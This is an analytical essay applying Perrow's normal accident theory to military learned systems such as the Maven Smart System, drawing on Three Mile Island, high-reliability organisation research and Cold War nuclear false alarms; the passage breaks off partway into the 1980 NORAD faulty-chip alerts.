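# Normal accident theory and the operational risk of opaque military AI

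## Learned systems in military use

In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in some systems, because the parts affect one another in hidden ways and a failure spreads faster than people can respond. He was writing about technology such as nuclear power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. Armed forces have since adopted software that learns its behaviour from data and whose makers often cannot explain that behaviour. Such software now identifies tanks in drone video, proposes plans of attack and steers drones that have lost their radio links. A few weapons use it to choose targets.

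### How engineers make a learned system

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules written by engineers. An early air-defence computer, by contrast, used written rules to sort radar tracks into missiles, hostile aircraft and friendly aircraft. The radar supplied a few values for each track, such as speed, height, heading and whether the aircraft answered an electronic identification signal, and engineers wrote tests on those values. A simplified test might label an object a missile if it is descending steeply, moves faster than a set speed and gives no identification reply. Such a rule could mislabel a friendly aircraft in a steep descent, but an investigator could find and read the rule after the accident.

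Nobody can write that sort of rule for a tank seen from a drone. A video frame is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, and no set of thresholds on them separates a tank from a lorry. So engineers work from examples. People go through thousands of images and mark the tanks. The engineers then take a model, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it (the parameters), and let a computer adjust them. Write the model as f(x, θ), where x is an image and θ stands for all the parameters together. At the start θ is random and the output is worthless. The computer feeds in an image, compares the output with the human label y, measures the error, and nudges every parameter a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. It does this over and over, in search of the θ that gives the lowest value of

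average error = (1/n) × Σ error( f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ )

over all n labelled examples. This is training. At no point does anyone tell the machine what a tank is, and the finished θ is a long list of numbers with no such definition in it.

Engineers then test the trained model on labelled images they have held back. If it finds 900 tanks out of 1,000, they report 90 percent, a figure that holds for tanks photographed in much the same way as those in the test. Once deployed, the model processes images that nobody has labelled. An image recogniser's parameters usually stay fixed until engineers retrain it, but newer general-purpose models change much more often. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that suppliers update these models every few months, so a test of one version becomes a less and less reliable guide to the version in use.

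Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that did most to bring this method into American operations, went through all of these steps in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) bases its account on a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. A colleague of the project's founder, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one particular object appeared, which was enough to win over the deputy secretary of defense. By the end of the year the team had algorithms running in Somalia, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, the operators later found the software somewhat useful. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

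*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that training a single algorithm takes about 10,000 accurately labelled images, and an encyclopedia entry, *Project Maven*, gives a figure of at least 4 million for the whole training set. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained in the same way on a far larger scale. They first learn to predict the next word in passages of text from websites, books and computer code. The breadth of this text makes them useful for so many tasks that no one can list in advance everything a user might ask them to do, which makes them harder to test than a tank recogniser.

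### Four uses, and where the human decision falls

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about "military AI" treat very different machines as if they were the same, and that an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. Accident risk depends most on the points at which a person still makes decisions.

Target recognition software finds and labels objects in sensor data. Maven's vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. An analyst is supposed to check the label, and someone else later decides whether to attack.

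Decision support means software that sorts information or ranks options for a commander. It predates machine learning. Wood and colleagues date it to the 1970s, when engineers built it from hand-made decision trees. Today, a function in Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons available to strike a chosen target. A person chooses from the list and gives the order, but the software has already determined which options appear and how they are ranked.

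Autonomous navigation lets a vehicle reach its destination without a pilot. In June 2025, small Ukrainian drones struck several Russian airfields in an attack that Ukraine called Operation Spiderweb. Russian jamming had cut the drones' satellite positioning and radio links, and according to James and Brahimi (2025), in *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare*, they continued using built-in sensors and pre-programmed decision-making. In such a case, people make their decisions early, when they choose the airfield and launch the drone, and nobody can call it back once the link is lost.

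The last category is weapons that select their own targets. Kraus mentions an American project, described in Manson's book, to develop an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. People decide only where and when to launch such a weapon. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. Under the directive, senior officials are to check that a weapon allows for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center thinks a broad human choice about where and how to use the weapon may be enough to meet this requirement.

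These uses overlap. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile targeting", in which a drone under human control loses its link near the end of an attack and finishes it by itself. A person can also be present but contribute very little. An army artillery targeter told Manson about clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, and GZERO Media (2026) adds that the targeter had little insight into why the machine had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Both accounts can be true, since a commander can make the final decision on a list that nobody has had time to check.

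Many military uses of AI are far removed from weapons. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists logistics, training, translation and cyber defence, and cites more than 200 uses at the US Defense Logistics Agency alone.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the software platform that grew out of Project Maven. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

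Maven takes in nearly everything the military's sensors and intelligence staff produce, including drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since. All of it appears on one map. A user can click on a detected object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and then watch the result through the same sensors. Staff used to do this by carrying detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Joining those systems is Maven's main attraction, and it is also the feature most relevant to normal accident theory, which deals with hidden interactions between parts.

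Maven added a language model later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks, and Claude then did Maven's language work. Users asked it about the state of the battlefield in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible courses of action, and that they can search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time. People therefore now read the vision models' output along with that of a language model that has processed it. Other tools summarise documents that users upload, or help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

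By late 2026 Maven was close to standard equipment. Kraus lists all the main American services among its users, along with commands from Europe to space, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, but it extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. The Marine Corps figures are firmer. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that about 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month last summer, and that a licence dated 1 October opened it to every command in the service, including the reserves. Officials also told Terrill's outlet that Maven handles about 6 million pages of text a day.

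The best-known claim about Maven is that it raised the number of targets American forces could deal with in a day from fewer than 100 to about 1,000 with computer vision, and then to 5,000 with language models. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying an extract from Manson's book, credits these numbers to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's vision models. CSIS, citing the same book, reports that an anonymous NGA official described a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. These multiples match Hvylya's figures, so both reports appear to repeat one claim, made by people with a stake in the programme.

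The war that the United States began against Iran in early 2026, under the name Operation Epic Fury, gives something to hold it against.

| Figure | Average per day | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 targets a day with language models | 5,000 | NGA officials, through Manson |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | 1,000 | Think-tank and press reports |
| More than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours | 500 | Defense Department officials |
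| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | about 340 | Pentagon data |

The last row is from Kane and Chaudhry, and the row above it is from Terrill. At 5,000 targets a day, the total over 38 days would have been 190,000. The 5,000 therefore makes sense only as a capacity, the number of targets the system can process on a very good day. This fits GZERO Media's word, "process", better than Hvylya's, "hitting". The wartime rate was about one-fifteenth of that capacity. It also fell quickly after the first day, perhaps because planners had prepared the opening target list in advance.

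The people involved work at a high tempo. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds, although many people share the work. Kane and Chaudhry cite a goal among intelligence officials of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its Maven targeting cell with about 20 people and claimed to match a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If a cell of 20 had to meet the hourly goal, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

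### Operational risk

Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled publicly in 2026 over Claude, Maven's language model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of military contracts. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a month after a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still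 open on 20 November, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. About 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers by September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

Anthropic's two refusals, over surveillance and weapons, rest on different objections. The objection to surveillance is legal and moral, and it would apply even if the system did exactly what its users wanted. The objection to weapons is mostly that they would do something else. Operational risk is the probability and consequences of a system doing what its users did not intend, and a system's legality does not determine how much of this risk it carries. The Pentagon has its own operational concern, which the appeals court took seriously, that a model with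 too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

In the simplest model, if a system runs n times a day, and each run has a probability p of an unintended result that does an average harm c, the expected harm per day is n × p × c. If p were one percent, for illustration, 340 runs a day would produce three or four unintended results on average, and 5,000 runs would produce fifty, with the same software. The real p for Maven is unknown. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct, and the Pentagon office that oversees much of the testing lost about half its staff in 2025.

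Multiplying n, p and c also assumes that failures happen one at a time and do not grow. If small failures combine into large ones, or a thousand units fail together, a calculation based on tests of single units will greatly underestimate the risk. Whether accidents with learned systems are avoidable depends a good deal on how often that happens. Armed forces need better testing, training and discipline to prevent avoidable accidents, but if some are unavoidable, they must either accept them or leave certain systems out of service.

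Accidents involving learned systems may not be a new kind of accident. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity, computers and the internal combustion engine. Armed forces have lived with the failures of all three for decades, and anyone who thinks learned systems are different has to say how.

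## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Charles Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators at the time usually looked for a broken machine or a careless operator. Perrow read the reports and came to think that the cause was instead how the plant and its organisation fitted together. He set out this idea in a 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, and extended it to other industries in his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, which he updated in 1999.

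### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives the engineering facts in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, as does the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island in its findings.

The reactor had two water circuits. Water in the primary circuit flowed through the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, and passed its heat to a secondary circuit, where water turned to steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which had a relief valve at the top, controlled the pressure in the primary circuit.

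At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding the secondary circuit at Three Mile Island stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown. Backup pumps should have taken over the cooling, but closed valves had put both backup lines out of service, as the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) reported a week later. Pressure in the primary circuit rose and the relief valve opened, as it should. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

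Emergency pumps then started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor vessel had no gauge for its water level, so the operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, which was high. Normally, a high level there meant that water covered the core. But water was moving towards the open valve at the top of the pressurizer while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit, so the pressurizer gauge read high as the reactor emptied. The operators had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, so they cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators turned those off too, and the core overheated.

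More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Hot cladding also reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which ignited inside the containment building, but the building held. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

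Perrow restates his reading of these events in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. He counts four failures, three of which had happened before and one in a newly installed safety device. (The NRC's bulletin lists six, so the count depends on what one treats as a separate failure.) In Perrow's account, the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The instruments gave correct readings that misled the operators, who made things worse by doing what they had been trained to do.

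Some of the hidden connections were in how parts were classified. The NRC's safety reviews concentrated on parts labelled "safety-related". The President's Commission found that the relief valve lacked this label because a second valve behind it, the block valve, could stop a leak, and that the block valve lacked it because the relief valve was in front of it.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, a part breaks or a person errs, and the damage follows in a way that people can understand and could have prevented. These accidents are far more common, and he attributes them to pressure to produce, investigators who find it convenient to blame the operator, and companies that can leave the public to bear the consequences. A system accident, or normal accident, comes from several small failures that interact in ways nobody foresaw.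 Perrow calls it normal because such accidents, however rare, are an inherent possibility of the system.

Whether a system is prone to normal accidents depends on two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Its signs include parts that sit close together, feedback loops, controls that interact, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly, as the pressurizer gauge did. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one is interactively complex, because trouble can travel backwards through the process. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle stops the line but has no unexpected effects at the far end.

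Tight coupling means that parts have no slack between them, so a failure in one passes to the next before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled system, the steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and only one method works. Designers have to build in any buffers beforehand, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise a substitute when something fails.

Perrow plots the two properties against each other, which gives four cells.

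| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When a dam fails, people can understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but its staff have time to respond. Another teacher can take the class of one who falls ill, and a dean can reverse a bad decision the next month. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions and little time to respond to them, and Perrow puts aircraft, chemical plants and weapon systems in the same category.

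Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also pose an organisational dilemma. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity calls for local discretion, because only the people next to the equipment can make sense of an unusual combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organisation can do both at once, and he found that risky systems usually tended towards central control. At Three Mile Island, neither level did well. The operators misread the plant, and the President's Commission found that supervisors who took charge later were also slow to recognise the damage. Perrow credits someone who arrived with a fresh view, about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

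Perrow offers three policies for systems that could kill hundreds of people in one accident: abandon the technology, scale it back sharply so that an accident does less harm, or completely redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Redesign need not mean starting from scratch. One of his examples is the spent fuel pool, which has no engineering reason to sit on top of a reactor.

### Why accidents would be inevitable

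The argument for inevitability has five premises.

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies.
2. In an interactively complex system, some combinations of small failures will be ones that no designer or trainer foresaw, and the safeguards may not work against them.
3. Tight coupling lets the trouble spread before anyone has understood it.
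4. Extra safeguards cannot bring the risk to zero, because each one adds parts and interactions of its own.
5. People go on operating the system, many thousands of times.

Let p be the probability that a single operation ends in a system accident. If p stays the same and the operations are independent, all n of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one accident is

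1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 in 100,000, that comes to about 10 percent after 10,000 operations, 63 percent after 100,000, and over 99.99 percent after a million. The value of p is only an illustration, but large values of n are realistic. At the average rate of the 2026 Iran campaign, about 340 strikes a day, American forces would reach 100,000 strikes in under ten months. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) reasons this way about weapons that select their own targets. He writes that better testing can lower the risk, but that failures are inevitable over a long enough time.

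An accident that is inevitable in the long run may still be unlikely during a system's working life. If p, the probability of an accident per operation, were 1 in a billion, the same 100,000 operations would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the force would probably retire the system before anything went wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, take this point from earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait exceeds the system's working life. The premises alone therefore don't give a commander a reason to reject a system, because that requires an estimate of p.

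Perrow is clear that the argument does not show that a catastrophe will happen. In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of gas that killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the figures he gives. The US government later counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as bad. None was, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, a crowd of people close by and no warning. The explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant.

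If one system accident in 20 becomes a catastrophe, the 63 percent chance of an accident over 100,000 operations means only about a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe. The share of accidents that become catastrophes is probably higher for weapons than for chemical plants, because a misdirected missile can cause one without the unfavorable wind that a toxic leak may need. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that a machine that kills when it works properly is far more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

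### The objections

Critics of the theory, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, have long complained that nobody has defined complexity and coupling well enough to measure them. If analysts call a plant complex because it had a strange accident, and linear because it did not, then no accident record could count against Perrow. He is sometimes open to this criticism, as in his discussion of the year 2000 computer problem. Many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a cascade of failures. Many small systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought", so he was judging coupling by the outcome. In response to the wider complaint, he cites a study by Wolf and Berniker, who measured both properties in chemical plants, and he reports that their results support the theory and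 even extend it. The study covers only one industry, but it does suggest that researchers can, with enough effort, measure the properties before an accident happens.

A more damaging objection concerns Three Mile Island, Perrow's model case. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, contrasts Perrow's technological explanation of major accidents with one based on management failures, and the official record contains considerable evidence for the latter. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. They avoided a serious accident because the plant was running at 9 percent power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote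 in an internal memo that it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the same event at full power would have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar warnings, but nobody passed the right instructions on to the plants. The President's Commission found that the core at Three Mile Island would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

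Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) generalise from cases like this in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl, but organisations failed to act. They call it a misconception that these disasters were freak events arising from unforeseeable interactions.

Perrow replies that hindsight makes warnings easy to pick out. After an accident, investigators find conditions A and B and blame them, but they seldom visit the plants that had A and B and no accident. He gives the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe. After it had a gas leak, the inspectors returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. Perrow grants that the company at Three Mile Island had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he was alarmed by the thought that trying hard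 would only have postponed one.

The hindsight point is fair, but Three Mile Island is still a poor example of a normal accident. More than a year beforehand, the Davis-Besse warning described the right valve, the misleading gauge and the operators' mistake. A 1974 federal study had also put the probability of such an accident high enough that the country should have expected one within the roughly 400 reactor-years it had run by 1979. If "expected" means one on average, the formula above again gives a 63 percent chance of at least one. The accident was therefore likely, as Perrow would say, but it was also foreseen, which his definition rules out. It is good evidence that complexity and coupling make a bad situation very hard to manage once it starts, but weak evidence that nobody could have prevented it. Other evidence for unavoidable catastrophes is scarce too. Perrow himself writes that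 Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, and that people could clearly have avoided all four.

The engineer Nancy Leveson disputes the premise about safeguards. In her field, system safety, an accident is a failure of control in which the system enters a hazardous state and nothing brings it back. Engineers can therefore deal with hazardous states without predicting every route into them, just as a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without listing every way it might sink. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning backups and extra safety devices. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature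 in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling, and these changes often make a system less complex. At Three Mile Island, a light wired to the valve's actual position would have shown the operators that it was stuck open.

Dulac and colleagues take Perrow to conclude that nobody should build the most dangerous systems, but the two sides are closer than they sound, because one of his three policies is complete redesign, which means making systems simpler and more loosely coupled. Their remaining disagreement is that Perrow expects redesign to be massive and inefficient, while Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They are probably right about many industrial plants. Weapons are a harder case because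 militaries often buy them for their speed, and adding the slack that makes a system safe also slows it down.

Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when no part has failed, because working parts can interact badly. Any version of the theory should accept this correction. A learned system that gives a wrong answer may be running exactly as its engineers built it, so an argument that starts from broken parts is too narrow.

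Aviation is the plainest test of the theory. Around 2000 Perrow wrote that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis", most of them preventable and some inherent in the system. That forecast was wrong, and 2017 was the first year of the jet age in which nobody died in a passenger jet crash. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits this record partly to investigators who draw lessons from every accident. Perrow could answer that aviation became safer by doing what he advised. He also wrote that most systems in the dangerous cell find ways out of it, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes. Dulac and colleagues similarly say that controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

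It also grew safer by learning. The 63 percent figure holds only if p is constant. If p instead starts at 1 in 100,000 and halves after every 100,000 operations, the expected number of accidents over all future time is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2, and the probability of at least one accident levels off at about 86 percent. If p starts ten times lower, that probability levels off at 18 percent. An accident is inevitable only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. The risk can also rise again. Within two years of that perfect year, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed after Boeing added a subsystem whose behaviour it had not properly explained to pilots. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing had cited the subsystem's good record in a military tanker as evidence that it was safe.

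### From reactors to AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that AI systems meet all the relevant conditions for normal accidents, and that many may be even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. Maas gives four reasons. AI systems are complex and opaque, so nobody can anticipate every way they will respond to the real world, or easily tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. They are also fast and tightly coupled, so a person supervising them may be unable to stop an error in time. The organisations that build and run them have goals other than safety. Competition, especially in war, pushes those organisations to deploy the systems early and run them at high speed on poor data.

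Most of this would be true without machine learning. Maas cites an estimate of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which applies to all software. Speed and tight coupling depend on what people connect a program to, and trading programs that follow written rules can crash a market. Shipyards and chemical companies also have conflicting goals. Arms races are older than computers, and so is the habit of trusting automatic systems too much. Maas illustrates this habit with the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

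Learned systems add the problem of opacity. An investigator can inspect a stuck valve, but a learned system's parameters are much harder to read. This opacity is different from Perrow's interactive complexity, which concerns relations between the parts of a system. When a single opaque part sits in a slow, simple process, an error has little to combine with. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI systems behave like other complex systems, in that small defects spread widely and failures may be correlated. They add that AI with few connections to other systems probably poses less severe risks.

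Maas notes that operators may not know what a near-miss looks like in an AI system, and so may get few warnings before a serious failure. This consequence of opacity deserves more weight than he gives it. At Davis-Besse the near-miss was visible, and an engineer could write a memo about it. When a recogniser labels a lorry as a tank and an analyst happens to reject the label, the error may leave no trace that anyone would think to study. Aviation reduced its risk by studying near-misses. If armed forces can't recognise them, p may not fall, and a supplier who replaces the model every few months may change p without anyone noticing. This is a better reason to expect normal accidents from learned systems than the general claim that AI is complex.

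Maas allows two exceptions. Where human organisations act slowly on a program's output, as courts do with software that advises on sentencing, people have time to catch mistakes. In transport and health care, everyone involved also wants the system to be safe and has reason to share lessons. He thinks neither exception holds on a battlefield. That is too sweeping for current military uses of AI, because coupling varies so much between them. A logistics forecast can usually wait a few hours. The manual transfers that Maven replaced were a nuisance, but their delays also provided slack. Maven removed much of it, though an analyst who has time to check a label still provides some. There is almost no slack when a drone selects its own target after losing its radio link.

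Maas tentatively suggests remedies that follow from the same two properties. Users can reduce the opacity or the coupling, limit a system's speed and autonomy outside the conditions its makers intended, and run a mixture of different models so that they don't all fail together. He warns against relying on a human in the loop, who without other changes may be there mainly to take the blame.

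## Sagan's nuclear near-misses and the case for highly reliable organisations

Perrow doubted that any organisation could combine the central control that tight coupling requires with the local discretion that complexity requires. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied three that seemed to do so: air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid, and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers call these high reliability organisations because their culture, training and structure are said to let them run hazardous technology with very few accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this hopeful view and Perrow's against the safety record of American nuclear weapons.

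### Aircraft carriers

One would expect constant accidents on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes a young crew landing jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs. Nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months, and nobody on board knows every task the ship depends on.

Their best evidence concerns the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing jet by its tail hook. Separate teams set four engines by hand to suit each incoming aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and speak up when one sounds wrong. In April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, which brought the total to about a million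 settings, and it had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Across the whole fleet, experienced deck officers could recall six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

The researchers credit this record to habits that most organisations would find wasteful. Commanders pursue efficiency only as far as safety allows. Several people check each critical task, and many can do one another's jobs. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and is not punished for being wrong. The crew trains constantly, and the ship's written procedures are largely a record of past mistakes. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick gave the school's answer to Perrow's dilemma, which is that long training gives people the same assumptions, so leaders can let them decide for themselves and still know roughly what they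 will do.

The evidence is good for landings and much thinner for anything else. The team chose organisations that already looked successful, so it could not show that failing ones lacked the same habits. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, acknowledges that the first studies covered units such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole ship. The *Enterprise* itself ran aground off San Diego around the time of the research, perhaps partly because its crew was trying to combine two exercises. The habits can also lapse quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American patient-safety foundation, describes how the submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members failed to question their captain, although their jobs required them to. According to the newsletter, the submarine's culture of reliability had disappeared within hours.

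### Two sets of predictions

Nuclear weapons look like a hard test of Perrow's theory. The forces that handle them have had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. If the theory described even these forces well, it would deserve attention elsewhere.

| | High reliability view | Normal accident view |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with readiness, budgets and careers |
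| Redundancy | Backups catch failures | Backups add hidden interactions and tempt people into risks |
| Authority | A shared culture lets people on the spot decide well | No structure suits both tight coupling and complexity |
| Training | Constant practice keeps skills sharp | Nobody can practise for an accident that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations correct themselves after errors | Blame and secrecy distort the lessons |

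Neither side predicts a number of accidents, so Sagan looked at how close calls unfolded and at what the organisations did afterwards.

### Cuba, 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces were on high alert. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had been told to expect no drills, so they thought a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

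Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, that a missile was on its way from Cuba to Florida. A test tape was simulating such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators thought one confirmed the other. Nobody caught the mistake before the predicted time of impact, which passed without an explosion. The air force had started using this radar during the crisis as an extra safeguard. The public got no explanation of such episodes, which stayed virtually unknown for many years, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified files with commentary.

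### The simulated attack of 1979

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. In a second call, he was told the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

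NORAD had been testing software on the computer that also ran its live warnings, and test data simulating a Soviet attack had appeared on the live displays. Staff found the error because they could check the satellites and radars separately. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made people more sceptical of the warning.

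Pentagon officials told the press that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But after four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported that nobody could reproduce the failure and that a person, the computer or both might have caused it. He assured the air force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but the next false alert came eleven weeks later.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alert it got a test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Officers told a visiting senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. But according to the headline of a later National Security Archive release, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alert that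 an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with the officers' account.

### The faulty chip of 1980

The alerts of the following summer arose from a safety measure, the constant stream of messages that NORAD sent to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in a small computer that prepared the messages began turning some of the zeros into twos.

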